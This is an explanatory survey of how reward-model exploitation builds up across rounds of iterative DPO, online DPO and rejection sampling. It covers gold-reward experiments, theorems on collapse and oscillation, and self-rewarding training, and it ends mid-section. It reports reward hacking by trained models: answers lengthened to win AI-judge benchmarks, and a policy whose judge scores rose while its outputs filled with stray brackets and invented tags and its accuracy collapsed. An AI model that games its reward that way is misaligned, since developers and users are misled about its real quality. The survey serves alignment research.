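# Growth of reward-model exploitation across rounds of iterative and online preference optimization

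## How multi-round preference training works and how exploitation is measured

Developers might train a chat model in four rounds. In each round, the model writes answers, a scoring model rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind of answer more likely. The scores could rise and the answers could get longer every round, even though people who compare the fourth version with the second find the fourth no better.

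Preference training raises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what people would actually prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes reward-model exploitation, or overoptimization, as a proxy reward that keeps rising while the model's true quality levels off or gets worse. A round, or iteration, is one cycle of sampling answers from the current model, scoring them and training on the scores. Many developers now train in rounds, so it matters whether the rounds themselves make exploitation worse.

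### From preference pairs to a training objective

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt x and two answers, of which an annotator prefers one, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. To turn pairs into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a number r(x, y), the reward, and puts the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ at

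P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. A reward model is a neural network, often a copy of the language model with a single number as its output, which developers fit so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible under this formula.

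The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer's score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. If developers fit a new reward model each round, the scores from different rounds have no common zero, and a rise in the mean score from 3 in round one to 4 in round two may be meaningless.

With a reward model in hand, developers train the language model (the policy, written π) to maximize

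E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here E is the average over prompts and over the answers the policy generates for them. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of an earlier model, normally the one from just before preference training. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution of answers is from the reference's, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. A small β means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimization. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near answers like those the reward model learned from, which are the only ones it scores accurately.

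The older way to maximize this objective is reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization or DPO. The best policy for the objective has a known formula, and solving that formula for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels whenever two answers to the same prompt meet. So the policy can double as its own reward model, and developers can fit it to preference pairs directly by minimizing

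L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

where E is now the average over the pairs in the dataset. Each ratio measures how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the reference. At the start the policy equals the reference, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. It falls as training raises y⁺ relative to y⁻. The role of β is easiest to see with numbers. For the policy to imply a 90% preference on one pair, the gap between the two log ratios has to reach 4.4 nats if β is 0.5, and 22 nats if β is 0.1.

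DPO doesn't need a reward model in its loss, but a person or a model still has to label the preference pairs. People can label a fixed dataset. When the policy generates new answers every round, human labeling is slow and expensive, so a reward model or an AI judge usually labels the pairs instead. In multi-round DPO, the proxy reward is that labeler's judgment.

### Three ways to run the rounds

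Iterative DPO uses a few large rounds. The starting model M₀ writes several answers to each of, say, 20,000 prompts. The labeler scores them, and the developers pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one for each prompt. They run DPO on these pairs with M₀ as the reference to produce M₁. In round two, M₁ writes the answers.

Recipes differ in what else changes in round two. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists one iterative method whose loss uses the latest model as its reference, so each round measures departure from a new starting point. Another method reuses part of the old data and regenerates only the answers with low reward, because generating answers takes about 70% of training time. In a third, called Self-Rewarding, the policy grades its own answers, so the judge changes whenever the policy does.

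Online DPO shrinks each round to a single gradient step. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), each round samples two answers per prompt from the current policy, has an AI judge choose the better one, and updates the policy with one gradient step on the DPO loss. The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the judge was a large version of the same model. The judge scored each pair in both orders because judges tend to favor one position. Each step used 128 examples, and runs lasted around 12,000 steps. The weights carry over from step to step, and each batch of pairs is used once. The judge never changes, and the reference stays at the starting model.

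Online methods commonly keep the penalty tied to the oldest model, even though the answers come from newer models as the policy changes. *BPO* (2024) objects to this and ties the penalty to the model that produced the answers instead.

One test by Guo and colleagues shows how closely a policy follows its labeler. They told the judge to prefer shorter answers, and the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, with quality still above that of the starting model. A labeler with a mild preference for long answers can make a policy's answers longer, even without an instruction to favor length.

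Multi-round rejection sampling is the simplest of the procedures. The policy writes K answers per prompt, the reward model picks the best, and developers fine-tune the policy to imitate the winners, then repeat with the new policy. Plain imitation uses no losing answers, reference model or β, so the strength of a round depends on K and how long the fine-tuning lasts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the known result that choosing the best of K answers moves the distribution by at most log K − (K − 1)/K nats, which is 0.64 nats for K = 4 and 3.2 for K = 64. This bound applies to the distribution of selected answers, which the fine-tuned model only approximates.

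| | Weights | Reference policy | Data | Reward model or judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | Continue, or restart from the original model | Fixed, or reset to the latest model | New pairs, alone or with old ones | Frozen, retrained, or the policy itself |
| Online DPO (as in Guo and colleagues) | Continue | Fixed at the starting model | New pairs at every step | Frozen |
| Multi-round rejection sampling | Continue or restart | None in the basic form | New winners, alone or with old ones | Frozen or retrained |

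### Three switches

Three of these choices bear most directly on whether exploitation can build up.

The reward model can be frozen or retrained between rounds. A frozen reward model keeps the same errors, and each round can train the policy to exploit them further. Wahi distinguishes this from co-adaptation, in which developers repair the evaluator and the policy then adapts to the repair. Retraining helps only if the new labels come from a better source than the reward model itself, because its own judgments of the latest answers give it no information about which of them were wrong. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared retraining on only the newest labels, on all labels so far, and on a sample of constant size from every round. They also tried combining the reward models from successive rounds by taking the mean or minimum of their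 scores or by averaging their weights.

If the reference model stays fixed across rounds, the penalty depends on the policy's total distance from the original model, so it grows as the policy moves away. Resetting the reference to the current policy each round means the penalty covers only the change made in that round, and no term in the objective keeps the policy near the original model.

Each round can start from the latest policy or from the original weights. Wolf and colleagues point out two risks in continuing from the latest policy. Later rounds may be unable to undo a bad habit from an earlier one, and the policy's answers may lose so much variety that there is little left to optimize. Restarting from the original weights avoids both risks but discards the training already done. Interpolation is a middle option that starts the next round from a blend of the weights before and after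 the previous round.

The effect of each setting depends on the others. If developers restart the weights, keep the reference at the original model and freeze the reward model, only the data passes from round one to round two, which limits how much exploitation can carry over. If they instead continue the weights and reset the reference, with the same frozen reward model, round two starts with the exploits learned in round one, and the policy can move further from there because its drift is now measured from the new reference. Two papers can both report "three rounds of iterative DPO" while using these very different setups.

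### The yardsticks and their weaknesses

Detecting exploitation requires a second measure that is kept out of training, because proxy reward rises whether or not the answers improve. Wahi recommends reporting the two measures separately, because the gap between them depends on the proxy's units.

In simulations, that second measure is the gold reward. Researchers treat a strong reward model's scores as the truth and use that model to label the training data for a proxy reward model. They then train the policy on the proxy alone. Wolf and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 70 million and 160 million. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to study summaries of Reddit posts. Gold reward is consistent and easy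 to compute for every checkpoint of every round, so it produces the cleanest curves in this field. But the gold model is a reward model too. If it overrates long answers, the proxy learns the same bias from its labels, and a drift toward longer answers counts as real improvement.

Human ratings come closest to measuring what developers care about. Guo and colleagues had three raters score answers from 1 to 5 and choose the best. On summaries, online DPO won 64% of comparisons against DPO on a fixed dataset and lost 8%. But the researchers had first picked the best-performing model from each method, so the ratings would not have shown a decline later in training. Rating every round would show such a decline, but it would be expensive. Raters also have biases, and can prefer a confident, well-formatted answer that they would not choose after checking it carefully.

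Because human ratings are so expensive, many published runs rely on benchmarks with an AI judge. Of these, AlpacaEval has the best-documented faults. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's raw win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise and 64.3% when it was prompted to give detail. A model can therefore raise its raw win rate a great deal in one round of training that only teaches it to write more.

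Their length-controlled win rate is meant to remove this effect. A logistic regression predicts the judge's verdicts from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it was than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction was. Setting the length term to zero then estimates the win rate at equal length. This correction shrank the swing to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. On the leaderboard, the DPO-trained Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, with the best of 16 answers selected, averaged 2,616 characters per answer against the baseline's 2,049, and its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude 3 Opus, which averaged 1,388 characters, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

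The corrected number has weaknesses that matter for training in rounds. It adjusts only for length, so it still reflects a judge's other biases, such as a preference for lists or for text like its own. Dubois and colleagues also put a mild penalty on the length coefficient to stop people from gaming the score with truncated answers, which makes the regression attribute wins to the model before length. When nearly all of a policy's answers are longer than the baseline's, as in late rounds of a run that lengthens answers, the two effects are hard to separate and some of the length bonus can be counted as quality. The correction also errs in the other direction, by removing credit for some useful content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* traces the effect of length on judges to the amount of information in an answer, and some of that information is useful to the reader.

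Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard from crowdsourced prompts in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. It follows a similar plan, with 500 harder questions, an AI judge and a fixed baseline. *LiveBench* (2024) found that two GPT-4 models did noticeably better on Arena-Hard than on questions with known answers, and attributed this to GPT-4 being the judge.

An AI-judged benchmark is therefore a second proxy. It can expose exploitation only where its errors differ from those of the training labeler, and the two are often similar models. Guo and colleagues trained on PaLM 2's preference labels and evaluated with Gemini Pro, which is better than using one model for both, but both models come from Google and may well share biases. Adding more benchmarks of the same type does not help much. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) compared rankings of eight leading models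 and found that those from preference benchmarks were similar to one another but not to those from conventional tests.

Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, can be scored without the judge. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics with a weak AI judge as the reward. In one run without any penalty, the model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%, even though the judge was given the correct solution. In a similar run with a smaller model, the judge's scores rose sharply while the answers filled with stray brackets and invented tags. The judge's own scores would not have revealed either failure.

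Checkable tasks measure little about advice, tone or explanation, where preference training has most of its effect. A fall in accuracy may also come from ordinary forgetting rather than exploitation. *LiveBench* reports a correlation of 0.91 between its checkable tasks and Chatbot Arena, which seems to contradict *Style Outweighs Substance*. Both are probably right, because almost any test separates strong models from weak ones, but the order of models close in ability, such as those from successive rounds of a single run, depends on the test.

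### Accumulated pressure and compounding

If every measure shows that round three is worse than round one, the cause could be the repeated rounds themselves or the total amount of optimization they add up to. Rejection sampling illustrates the difference. Suppose a team runs three rounds with a frozen reward model, sampling K = 4 answers per prompt, and fine-tuning copies the winning answers perfectly. In round two, each of the policy's four answers already scores as well as the best of four from the original model, so the winner is equivalent to the best of 16. After round three, it is equivalent to the best of 64. A single round with K = 64 would have produced the same result.

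Per-round strength is how far one round pushes the policy, which here is best-of-4. In other procedures, it also depends on β, the learning rate, the number of steps and the amount of data. Accumulated pressure is the total across rounds, which here is best-of-64. If the three-round policy exploits the reward model exactly as much as the policy from the single strong round, the number of rounds has no separate effect, and the team has optimized harder than it realized.

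In practice, a training round does not copy the winning answers perfectly. Fine-tuning on winners can narrow the range of answers available to the next round, a reset changes the reference model, and a retrained reward model introduces new errors or removes old ones. Compounding is any effect, harmful or helpful, that splitting the training into rounds has beyond the accumulated optimization pressure.

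Ackermann and colleagues compared training in rounds, with the reference model reset each round, to a single run, using the KL-penalized objective. In theory, k rounds with resets and penalty β have the same optimum as one run with penalty β/k, so five rounds at 0.3 should match a single run at 0.06. They trained a one-billion-parameter model both ways by reinforcement learning against the same frozen reward model. The proxy rewards came out about level, as predicted, but the gold reward was clearly higher with the resets. The test varies only whether the reference is reset, and it does not use DPO.

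Exploitation in multi-round training can come from chaining the rounds or from how hard they optimize in total, and the question is how much each contributes. A run in which length rises and quality stalls over three rounds fits either explanation until someone compares it with one stronger round at the same total optimization pressure. Such a matched round is much harder to run in the settings that attract most of the interest, which involve larger models, real users and several training options combined. If the cause is mostly total pressure, developers can keep their rounds and either stop earlier or raise β, but if it is mostly compounding across rounds, they have to change what carries over from one round to the next.

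## What theory predicts when rounds are chained

In the simplest mathematical version of a multi-round run, errors don't compound, even though each model generates the training data for the next. If the reward model stays frozen and every round reaches its optimum, several rounds produce exactly the same model as one round of stronger optimization. Most of the theory concerns what happens when those conditions fail.

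### The optimum of one round and of several

Take one prompt with a finite list of possible answers. Written out as a sum over these answers, the objective of one round is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Consider the policy

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward, as in DPO, gives r(y) = β log( π\*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. With this in place of r(y), the objective becomes

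β log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

The first term doesn't depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π\* is the only optimum. A full round therefore multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

If the developers then reset the reference to the new policy and keep the same reward model, round two multiplies by exp(r/β) again. Ackermann and colleagues chain the formula in this way and get, after k rounds,

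π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( k · r(y)/β ) = π_0(y) · exp( r(y) / (β/k) )

where π_0 is the original model and ∝ means "equal after rescaling". This is the optimum of a single round with penalty β/k. If the reference stays at the original model instead, every round has the same optimum, π_0 · exp(r/β), and further rounds add nothing once the policy has reached it. In this idealized setting, then, a frozen reward model does no extra damage in later rounds unless the developers also reset the reference.

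In a small example with β = 1, a prompt has three possible answers. A is dull, B is good, and C is rare and bad, but the reward model overrates it. Their original probabilities are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −1. With a reset before each round, the optimum moves as follows.

| Round | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | KL from the original model (nats) |
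|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 1.56 | −0.16 | 2.31 |

Each round multiplies the odds of B against A by about 2.7, and the odds of C against B by the same factor. At first, nearly all the shift in probability is from A to B, which is a real improvement, and C is so rare that multiplying its odds makes little difference. By round three, A has almost no probability left, and C grows at B's expense. Proxy reward rises by 0.29 in every round, so a developer who watched only proxy reward would think all four rounds were equally successful.

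Monitoring the penalty would not reveal the drift either, because each round consistently moves the policy only about 0.15 nats from that round's reference, while its distance from the original model grows to 2.31 nats.

The total optimization pressure makes the policy worse here, and the rounds only apply that pressure in stages. One round at β = 1/4 reproduces the last row of the table exactly, and one round at β = 2/3 gives a gold reward of 0.61, which is better than any of the four rounds.

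### Where the equivalence fails

Real training differs from this account in at least three ways: rounds stop before reaching their optimum, the policy learns from a limited number of fresh samples, and the reward model may change.

Incomplete optimization matters because two procedures with the same destination can stop at different places on the way. Ackermann and colleagues explain the higher gold reward of their runs with resets by the shape of the proxy reward. Suppose that true quality changes smoothly, so that two answers a distance δ apart can differ in true reward by at most Lδ, for some constant L. If the reward model's scores for two such neighbors differ by more than some larger amount g, it must be wrong about them. The reward model's excess prediction loss is then at least

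2 · ( σ(g) − σ(Lδ) )² · P(sharp pair)

where P(sharp pair) is the probability that two answers sampled from the policy are neighbors of this kind. A policy that sits on a narrow peak of the proxy reward produces many sharp pairs. If each round continues well after the proxy reward has stopped rising, training tends to drift off such peaks into flatter regions. A reset then lets the next round start from there.

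The proof treats answers as points in a continuous space and the policy as a normal distribution, neither of which is true of a language model. More importantly, it covers only errors that look like narrow peaks in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the reward can also be flat and wrong across a region. A general bonus for longer answers could easily produce such a region, and the theory does not predict that resets would help there.

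The equivalence fails with fresh samples because the formula assumes that training accounts for every possible answer. With four samples per prompt, the original model in the example has only a 4% chance of producing C, so a single strong round on its answers would usually miss the exploit. After two rounds, C has a probability of 0.14, and four samples have a 44% chance of including it. Repeated sampling can therefore find rare exploits, and it can find rare good answers in the same way.

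With unlimited data, this problem disappears only under a strict condition. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that DPO has the same optimum for every sampling distribution that covers all the answers if, and only if, the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Labels from a frozen reward model satisfy this condition if developers draw each one at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. Many recipes instead always label the higher-scoring answer the winner. DPO then has to fit a preference of 100%, which would take an infinite gap between the two log ratios, so the loss has no finite optimum at any β. The learning rate and number of steps then determine how far the policy moves in that round. The β/k rule is therefore only a rough guide for DPO as developers usually run it.

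The reward model is the third thing that can change. If round i uses reward model r_i and the reference resets each time, the exponents still add up:

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( ( r_1(y) + … + r_k(y) ) / β )

Chaining k rounds with different reward models is equivalent to one round at β/k against the average of those reward models. Suppose the developers in the example retrain the reward model after round two, and it now gives C its correct score of −1. Round three then raises the mean gold reward to 0.88, whereas with the frozen reward model it would have fallen to 0.30. No single round against the original reward model could do this, because the correction depends on labels for answers that the starting policy almost never wrote.

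Retraining the reward model helps in some simulations with a known gold reward, but it isn't guaranteed to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, explains that optimization keeps moving probability onto answers that were rare or absent in the preference data. Retraining adds labels for answers the policy has recently produced, but the next round of optimization can move the policy toward answers those labels don't cover.

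### Retraining on the policy's own answers

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can make matters worse. They model the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds to it. The leader is the policy, with parameters θ. The follower is the reward model, with parameters φ\*(θ), the best fit to labels on the answers that this policy writes. Write J(θ, φ) for the usual penalized objective. Since the reward model depends on the policy, the full effect of a change in θ has two parts:

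dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ\*/dθ)

Ordinary training uses only ∂J/∂θ, because it treats the reward model as fixed. The remaining part is what Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term: a change in the policy changes the next reward model's training data, which changes the next reward model's scores. They show that including it amounts to training on a different reward for each answer,

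r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ⟨ g, I(x, y) ⟩

Here I(x, y) is the influence function from robust statistics. It gives the shift in the reward model's parameters when this answer gets slightly more weight in the retraining data. The vector g is the direction of parameter change that would raise the policy's average score fastest. The inner product ⟨ g, I ⟩ is positive when retraining on the answer would raise that score and negative when it would lower it.

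The formula becomes easier to read under a rough approximation, in which the reward model takes one gradient step on the answer itself, with a squared-error loss. The extra term is then proportional to

−( r(x, y) − U(x, y) ) · ‖∇r(x, y)‖²

where U is the answer's true quality and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly its score responds to retraining. An overrated answer loses reward and an underrated one gains. The correction is only as good as the labels that supply U, though, and it leaves alone any bias that the labeler and the reward model share.

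Gauthier and colleagues claim that without the term, the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces the same errors, which they call alignment collapse. It isn't obvious why this should happen, because an overrated answer with an accurate label should lose its high score at the next retraining. In their own informal account, which is a weaker claim than reinforcement, the reward model may correct the region that the policy has exploited, but by then the policy has moved to another region that the data don't cover.

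In one case studied by Gauthier and colleagues, retraining fails for a clear reason. An answer is a point y in space, the reward model is linear, r(y) = w·y, and the penalty is β/2 times the squared length of y. The best answer for the policy is then y = w/β, which always lies along the direction of w. Every example the reward model receives therefore lies on the same line, and retraining can change the length of w but not its direction. They prove that, for small enough learning rates, this process settles beyond the best point on the line, so true quality is lower than it could be on that line and almost certainly lower than the best quality anywhere.

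Without weight decay, a mild pull of the parameters toward zero, the formulas imply that the proxy reward for the policy's answer equals the gold reward at this resting point. The reward model is wrong only about the alternatives, which the policy never writes. A developer who looked for exploitation by measuring the gap between proxy and gold reward would find none, although a better answer exists.

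The nonlinear test is a simulation in ten dimensions. True quality has a single peak with a height of 10, and the reward model is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 gradient steps, and the reward model then trains on 50 recent answers, five of them new. Under standard training, the policy moved toward the peak and then drifted away, but with the approximate correction it reached the peak. The pattern was the same across five random seeds. In this test, the correction used the true quality function, which no developer has.

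Gauthier and colleagues then varied the conditions for standard training. Widening the hidden layers from 32 units to 256 largely removed the collapse. Enlarging the store from one answer to 500 did not reliably prevent it, but keeping every answer from all previous rounds let standard training approach the peak. These are ordinary changes, and none of them restored the missing steering term. In this simulation, at least, the collapse depends on a reward model that is too small to represent true quality or that loses its old data.

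The theory also relies on an assumption that fails in the simulation. The derivation requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction and has a single lowest point. Otherwise, the best-fitting reward model may not be unique, in which case φ\*(θ) isn't well defined. The condition failed at all 81 checkpoints that Gauthier and colleagues tested. The approximate correction, which takes less compute, still pointed in nearly the same direction as the version with the full second-derivative matrix, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports using the approximation in practice, but the theorem still doesn't apply to the simulation.

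Their language-model experiment is small enough to run on a laptop. In each of 500 rounds, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated eight answers of at most 32 tokens to one prompt. The standard version used multi-round rejection sampling on the reward model's scores. Training updated only the reward model's last layer, using comparisons between the chosen answer and a reference answer. In place of human raters, a frozen copy of the same Llama model labeled as preferred whichever answer it assigned the higher probability per token.

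Both corrected versions added the steering term to the score when choosing among the eight answers. One computed the term from the stand-in rater's preferences. The other, called lookahead, estimated it from the reward model's latest update. If the update lowered an answer's score relative to the reference answer, the reward model had probably overrated that answer.

A judge built on Qwen3.5-9B then compared the final models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The version with access to the rater's preferences beat standard training in 63.22% of untied comparisons (440 to 256, with 121 ties). Lookahead won 54.63% of its untied comparisons (242 to 201, with 374 ties).

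The 63% result may have a simpler explanation than foresight. That version used the stand-in for the gold reward when choosing answers, and standard training didn't. Some of its wins may also reflect caution, because the judge was instructed to penalize confident false statements and several of the published sample answers from this version are close to refusals. One, for example, gives no information about a Gulf state whose name begins with "United". Lookahead is the fairer test, but its advantage is slight, with a reported one-sided p-value of 0.029 (about 0.06 two-sided).

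The experiment compares only final models from a single training seed. It doesn't track quality across the 500 rounds, so it can't show whether quality ever declined under standard training, as the theory predicts. This makes it weak evidence that retraining reinforces exploitation in language models. The steering term is still mathematically sound, and a developer who retrains the reward model has reason to keep old data and watch for blind spots.

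### Oscillation and collapse

Chen and colleagues study rounds without a reward model, in which the true preferences are fixed and known. For every pair of answers i and j, P_ij is the probability that people prefer i to j. These probabilities need not come from a single score per answer, so people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Most of their results concern identity preference optimization, or IPO, a relative of DPO that uses an answer's win probability directly as its reward. Chen and colleagues write β for the inverse of the penalty weight. With β as the penalty weight itself, one of their rounds is

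π_{t+1}(i) ∝ π_t(i)^α · π_0(i)^(1−α) · exp( w_t(i)/β )

where w_t(i) is the average probability that answer i beats an answer sampled in round t. Two settings control how far the loop refers to itself. The reference policy is a blend of the latest model and the original one, and α is the weight on the latest, so α = 0 means a fixed reference and α = 1 a full reset. The share of samples that come from the latest policy is λ, and the rest come from a fixed source.

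If the win rates in this formula were a frozen reward r, partial resets would make the policy converge to π_0 · exp( r / (β(1−α)) ), the same result as one round with penalty β(1−α). In the three-answer example, repeated rounds at α = 3/4 would converge to the policy that four full resets produced, with a gold reward of −0.16. At α = 1 there is no such limit, and the pressure grows for as long as training continues.

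The collapse theorem of Chen and colleagues is a more general version of this. It assumes that the answers have a clear ranking and that the preference between two answers is stronger the farther apart they stand in it, which is always the case under the Bradley-Terry model. With full resets, the policy then converges to the top-ranked answer with probability one. Its entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are, falls to zero. With α below 1 some variety survives, but the top answer's eventual probability is at least

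1 − 1 / ( exp( λδ / (2β(1−α)) ) − 1 )

where δ is a positive number that depends on how clearly people prefer each answer to the next. A weaker penalty or a more complete reset pushes this toward one. Using a more varied original model or fixed data source doesn't prevent the concentration.

Chen and colleagues also list sampling from the latest policy as a cause of collapse, but this bound doesn't establish that, because δ contains a factor of 1 − λ and the guarantee vanishes when all the samples come from the latest policy. Their single-round theorem supports the claim better. It shows that, under an additional condition on the preferences, sampling more heavily from the better answers widens the gaps between answers in the trained policy. For DPO they prove only a weaker, averaged version.

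Sampling better answers more often can also help IPO rank the best answer first. No fixed sampling distribution ensures this ranking for every set of preferences, but for any set with an overall winner, some distribution does. The distributions in the proof put more weight on the answers that people prefer, and a policy that has improved in earlier rounds samples in roughly this way.

Oscillation needs a cycle. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 1/2 + a. The even split between the three answers is a resting point, but Chen and colleagues prove that it is unstable if

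α² + a²λ² / (3β²) > 1

The policy then circles around the even split without settling. If a = 0.2, so that each winner takes 70% of the votes, and all samples come from the latest policy, the policy oscillates under a fixed reference when β is below about 0.12. At α = 0.9 the threshold rises to 0.26, and with a full reset the policy oscillates at any β. DPO's thresholds are four times as high because its condition has 16a² in place of a², so β = 0.1 with a fixed reference would be well inside the unstable range.

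There is also a condition that guarantees convergence for any preferences:

α + ( λ / (2β) ) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1

where the last factor is the largest amount by which the table of preferences, after subtracting one half from each entry, can stretch a vector. For the same three-answer cycle with a fixed reference, IPO is safe when β is above about 0.17. With a full reset the condition can never hold. The practical advice that follows is to keep some weight on the original reference, raise β, or mix in samples from a fixed source.

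In ordinary multi-round training, oscillation is a risk mainly when judges compare two answers directly or when groups of raters use different standards. A frozen reward model gives each answer a single score, so its preferences can't form a cycle. Chen and colleagues tested their equations on preferences from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people scored answers on five attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. For each pair among four answers to a prompt, they chose one attribute at random and turned the score difference into a preference probability. Switching attributes between pairs makes cycles more likely, but the final set had only 118 cyclic cases, compared with 4,924 with a strong ranking. They then ran the equations for 3,000 rounds, without training a language model. As predicted, stronger resets and weaker penalties produced larger swings in the cyclic cases and lower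 entropy in the others.

Collapse is the more relevant prediction, but it concerns a loss of variety, not exploitation. The theorem uses people's true preferences, so the policy collapses onto the answer they like best. If the preferences come from a flawed reward model, the same mathematics drives the policy toward the answer that model scores highest, regardless of that answer's gold reward.

### When the model rewards itself

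Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They study training in which the policy supplies its own reward, and they prove guarantees that they present as protection against collapse. Their reward is the log-probability that the current policy assigns to an answer, not a grade that the model writes for it, and they reset the reference policy every round.

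The one-round formula shows what this does. Multiplying π_t by exp( log π_t / β ) gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 + 1/β)

so T full rounds raise the original probabilities to the power (1 + 1/β)^T. If the reward stayed frozen at the original model's log-probabilities, the power would be only 1 + T/β. With β = 1 and four rounds, that is 16 against 5. A single round could still produce the same policy, but it would need a β of 1/15 instead of the 1/4 that the β/k rule suggests. Here the pressure multiplies from round to round, because each sharper policy is also a steeper reward.

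In the three-answer example, self-reward raises the probability of A, the dull answer that the original model happened to favor, from 0.60 to 0.70, 0.85, 0.97 and then 0.999. Mean gold reward falls from 0.38 to almost zero. Fu and colleagues would count this run as a success, because they define failure as too little probability on the model's own top answer. They acknowledge that the early rounds do not fit any outside preference.

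Their reason for using several rounds is statistical. A model with widely spread probabilities seldom writes its own top answer, so a limited sample contains little information about which answer that is. They measure this with a condition number, κ_0, the average over prompts of one divided by the top answer's probability. If that probability is 1% on every prompt, κ_0 is 100. For one round with n samples, they construct hard cases in which any algorithm leaves the top answer with a probability of one half or less on a share of prompts of at least roughly √(κ_0/n). For T rounds, the share of prompts on which the top answer has a probability of at most 1 − δ is, up to logarithmic factors, no more than

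( 1 / (γδ√n) ) · [ 1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up, and c is the lowest probability that any model in the run assigns to its top answer on any prompt. The theorem assumes that the model class contains the optimal policy for each round. It also assumes that β, which multiplies the log ratios in the loss, is at most about 1/√n, so every round optimizes strongly.

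The second term in the brackets, which Fu and colleagues emphasize, contains the influence of the original model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. However, c is defined over all rounds, including round zero, so it can't be higher than the original model's lowest confidence, and √κ_0 can't be larger than 1/√c. The term that vanishes is therefore at most as large as the term that stays, and going from one round to infinitely many improves the bound by at most a factor of two. A poor original model still weakens the bound after many rounds because it keeps c low. The theorem doesn't show that more rounds bring a large benefit, though it doesn't rule one out.

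The guarantee and the collapse theorem are compatible. Both describe training with full resets, and in both the policy concentrates on one answer. Chen and colleagues, who assume unlimited data and preferences from outside the model, count this loss of variety as a failure, while Fu and colleagues, who assume limited data and a reward from the model itself, count it as success. Neither paper's model includes a reward model whose errors the policy could exploit, so predicting gold reward from either one requires knowing which answer wins. With full resets in the three-answer example, the policy concentrates on B under true preferences, on A under the model's own confidence, and on C under the flawed reward model.

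## How much exploitation a single round produces

A policy can exploit a reward model badly in a single round. Since 2022, researchers have measured how the damage depends on the strength of the optimization, the size of the reward model and the amount of preference data. Their results are the baseline for any claim about repeated rounds.

### The original gold-reward experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the gold-reward method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters.

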